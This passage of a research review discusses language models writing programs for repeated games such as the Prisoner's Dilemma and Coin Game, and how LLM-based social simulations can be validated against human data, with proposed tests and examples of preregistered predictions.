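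In the experiments where Kimi-K2 rewrote its programs, the researchers did ten runs for every pairing of the cooperative, deceptive and purely score-maximising objectives. Each run had ten meta-rounds, and each meta-round was a full game. GPT-4o then judged how each new program related to the opponent's last one, and found no connection in only 9.9% of cases.

The programs themselves read their opponents' code much less after the first meta-round. Most of the adaptation came from the model rewriting its program between games. Hennes and colleagues built this division into their design by giving the model the opponents' code and the finished program only the previous moves. Anyone who writes about "agents that read each other" should therefore specify whether the program or the model that wrote it does the reading.

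The researchers included the Coin Game partly because it has no famous solution like tit-for-tat. Programs for the Coin Game became more complex over the meta-rounds, while those for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler. One Coin Game program looked a move ahead to predict the opponent's reply.

Cooperation was stable only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because the model recalled a cooperative strategy for that game alone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that strategy literature in the training data may have influenced the programs, but they suggest that reciprocity is harder to program in a grid game like the Coin Game. Describing a reciprocal strategy for that game in the prompt would help decide between these explanations, because a model that lacked only the idea should then be able to write the program.

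### From programs to people and institutions

Simulation is a good source of hypotheses about people. It costs little to run, it can cover group sizes and payoffs that would be impractical in a laboratory, and researchers have to state every assumption in code. If generated programs cooperate in groups of four but not in groups of 64, that is a reason to run the same experiment with people, but it isn't yet evidence about what people will do.

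Researchers often skip the second step. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations in which language models play interacting people. Main forms of validation included comparison with human data (12 studies), judgements by people or models of whether the behaviour seemed right (12), and loose agreement with a well-known social pattern (14). Some studies count more than once. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies failed to show that their models were accurate enough for their intended purpose.

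Agreement with a known pattern is weak support because many mechanisms can produce the same pattern. In one reviewed study, simulated users followed the first votes on a Reddit comment, as real users do, but more strongly. The simulation would have passed a check for the pattern alone.

Larooij and Törnberg's objection that language models are black boxes doesn't apply to the finished programs in a tournament, which can be inspected. But the lack of human data is just as serious a problem for programs, and readable code doesn't make up for it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. For a tournament, these would include the payoffs, the group size and what the players can observe.

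Direct comparisons show that models and people differ in more than one way. In a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated 28.5% of the time in one condition, while several open models did so more than 80% of the time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) repeated human experiments with six models and found that the models used familiar human rules of thumb but applied them more rigidly than people do.

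In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used data from 411 people who played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. They had four models play the same opponents under closely matched conditions. The strongest models won more often than people did and beat more complex opponents. The researchers then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's next move. The programs for the strongest models contained more elaborate predictions of the opponent than those for people. Models can therefore be too cooperative in one game and too good at predicting opponents in another, so no single correction would make them suitable stand-ins for people in both.

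Manning and Horton (2025) give an example of stronger evidence in *General Social Agents*. They began with a game in which each player requests an amount of money and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other. They gave GPT-4o agents instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning, and chose the mixture of agents that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. Months later they defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They preregistered this experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data.

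On average, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium. Because the games were a random sample, the result holds for the whole family of 883,320 games. The result covers only people's first choices in such games, so it doesn't extend to long relationships or retaliation.

Manning and Horton also explain why fitting existing data isn't enough. If people offer between $6 and $9 when dividing $20, an agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them perfectly. But the same instruction is useless when there is only $5 to divide. Agents based on historical figures or personality types likewise matched people in some versions of the original game but not in others.

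The table gives some examples of claims about people, firms and states that a tournament might suggest, with data that could test them.

| Claim | Data that could test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People stop contributing in large groups because they can't punish free-riders individually | Choices by people in small and large groups, with and without individual punishment | Contributions fall just as much when individual punishment is possible |
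| Firms that let AI write their pricing rules avoid price wars | Prices and costs in markets that adopted such rules at different times | Profit margins don't change after adoption, compared with similar markets |
| States answer tariffs in kind | Dated tariff decisions, including cases where a state could have retaliated and didn't | New tariffs are no more common after a rival's tariff than at other times |

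The last row includes cases without retaliation to avoid selection bias. Histories rarely cover tariffs that went unanswered, so a collection of famous trade wars would fit tit-for-tat well.

### Tests for each inference

A test for recall should vary a game's appearance separately from its payoffs. One version is a real Prisoner's Dilemma with new labels, numbers and story. The other keeps the famous name and story but swaps the payoffs of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, so that cooperating always earns more. Retaliation in this second game suggests recall, because answering a defection with a defection earns 1 point instead of 5. A model that retaliates in both versions is following a habit or a memory, while one that retaliates only in the real dilemma is at least responding to the payoffs.

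To test whether a model responds to incentives, the researcher first calculates where the best strategy changes, then picks values on both sides of that point. In Pal and colleagues' payoff series, the test could use *x* = 3, where Forgiver is safe, and *x* = 7, where it is exploitable. The experiment also needs changes that shouldn't matter, such as multiplying every payoff by ten or rewording the goal. If these change the strategy as much as the real change does, the model is reacting to the prompt rather than the incentives.

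A comparison of written programs with live play should use the same model and the same description of the game for both. The opponents should follow fixed scripts, as some do in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), so that every player faces the same behaviour. Some scripts must defect early so that the match reaches the situations that matter. Others should change strategy halfway through, because a program may contain no rule for such a change. Live models adjusted within a few rounds when opponents did this in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*.

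The researcher then compares how often the programs and the live model cooperate after each history, because they can have the same overall cooperation rate but react to the same history in opposite ways. With 50 independent answers per history, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The researcher judges the difference between the model and its programs against the difference between two separate batches of live play, which shows how much the model's own behaviour varies.

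Human data should come from people who saw the same rules, payoffs and information. Matching their average isn't enough, because a population where everyone cooperates half the time has the same average as one where half always cooperate and half never do, but the two would react very differently to a newcomer who defects. Data that the researcher used to adjust the prompts can't also be used to test the agents.

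The strictest test is a prediction published before anyone collects the data. It should state the expected direction and size of an effect, the family of games it covers and the result that would refute it. It should also name a simple forecast that the simulation has to beat, such as the cooperation rate in the most similar published experiment. Manning and Horton made this kind of comparison for a small set of new games, and in some of them their simulations were better predictors than the most relevant earlier human data.
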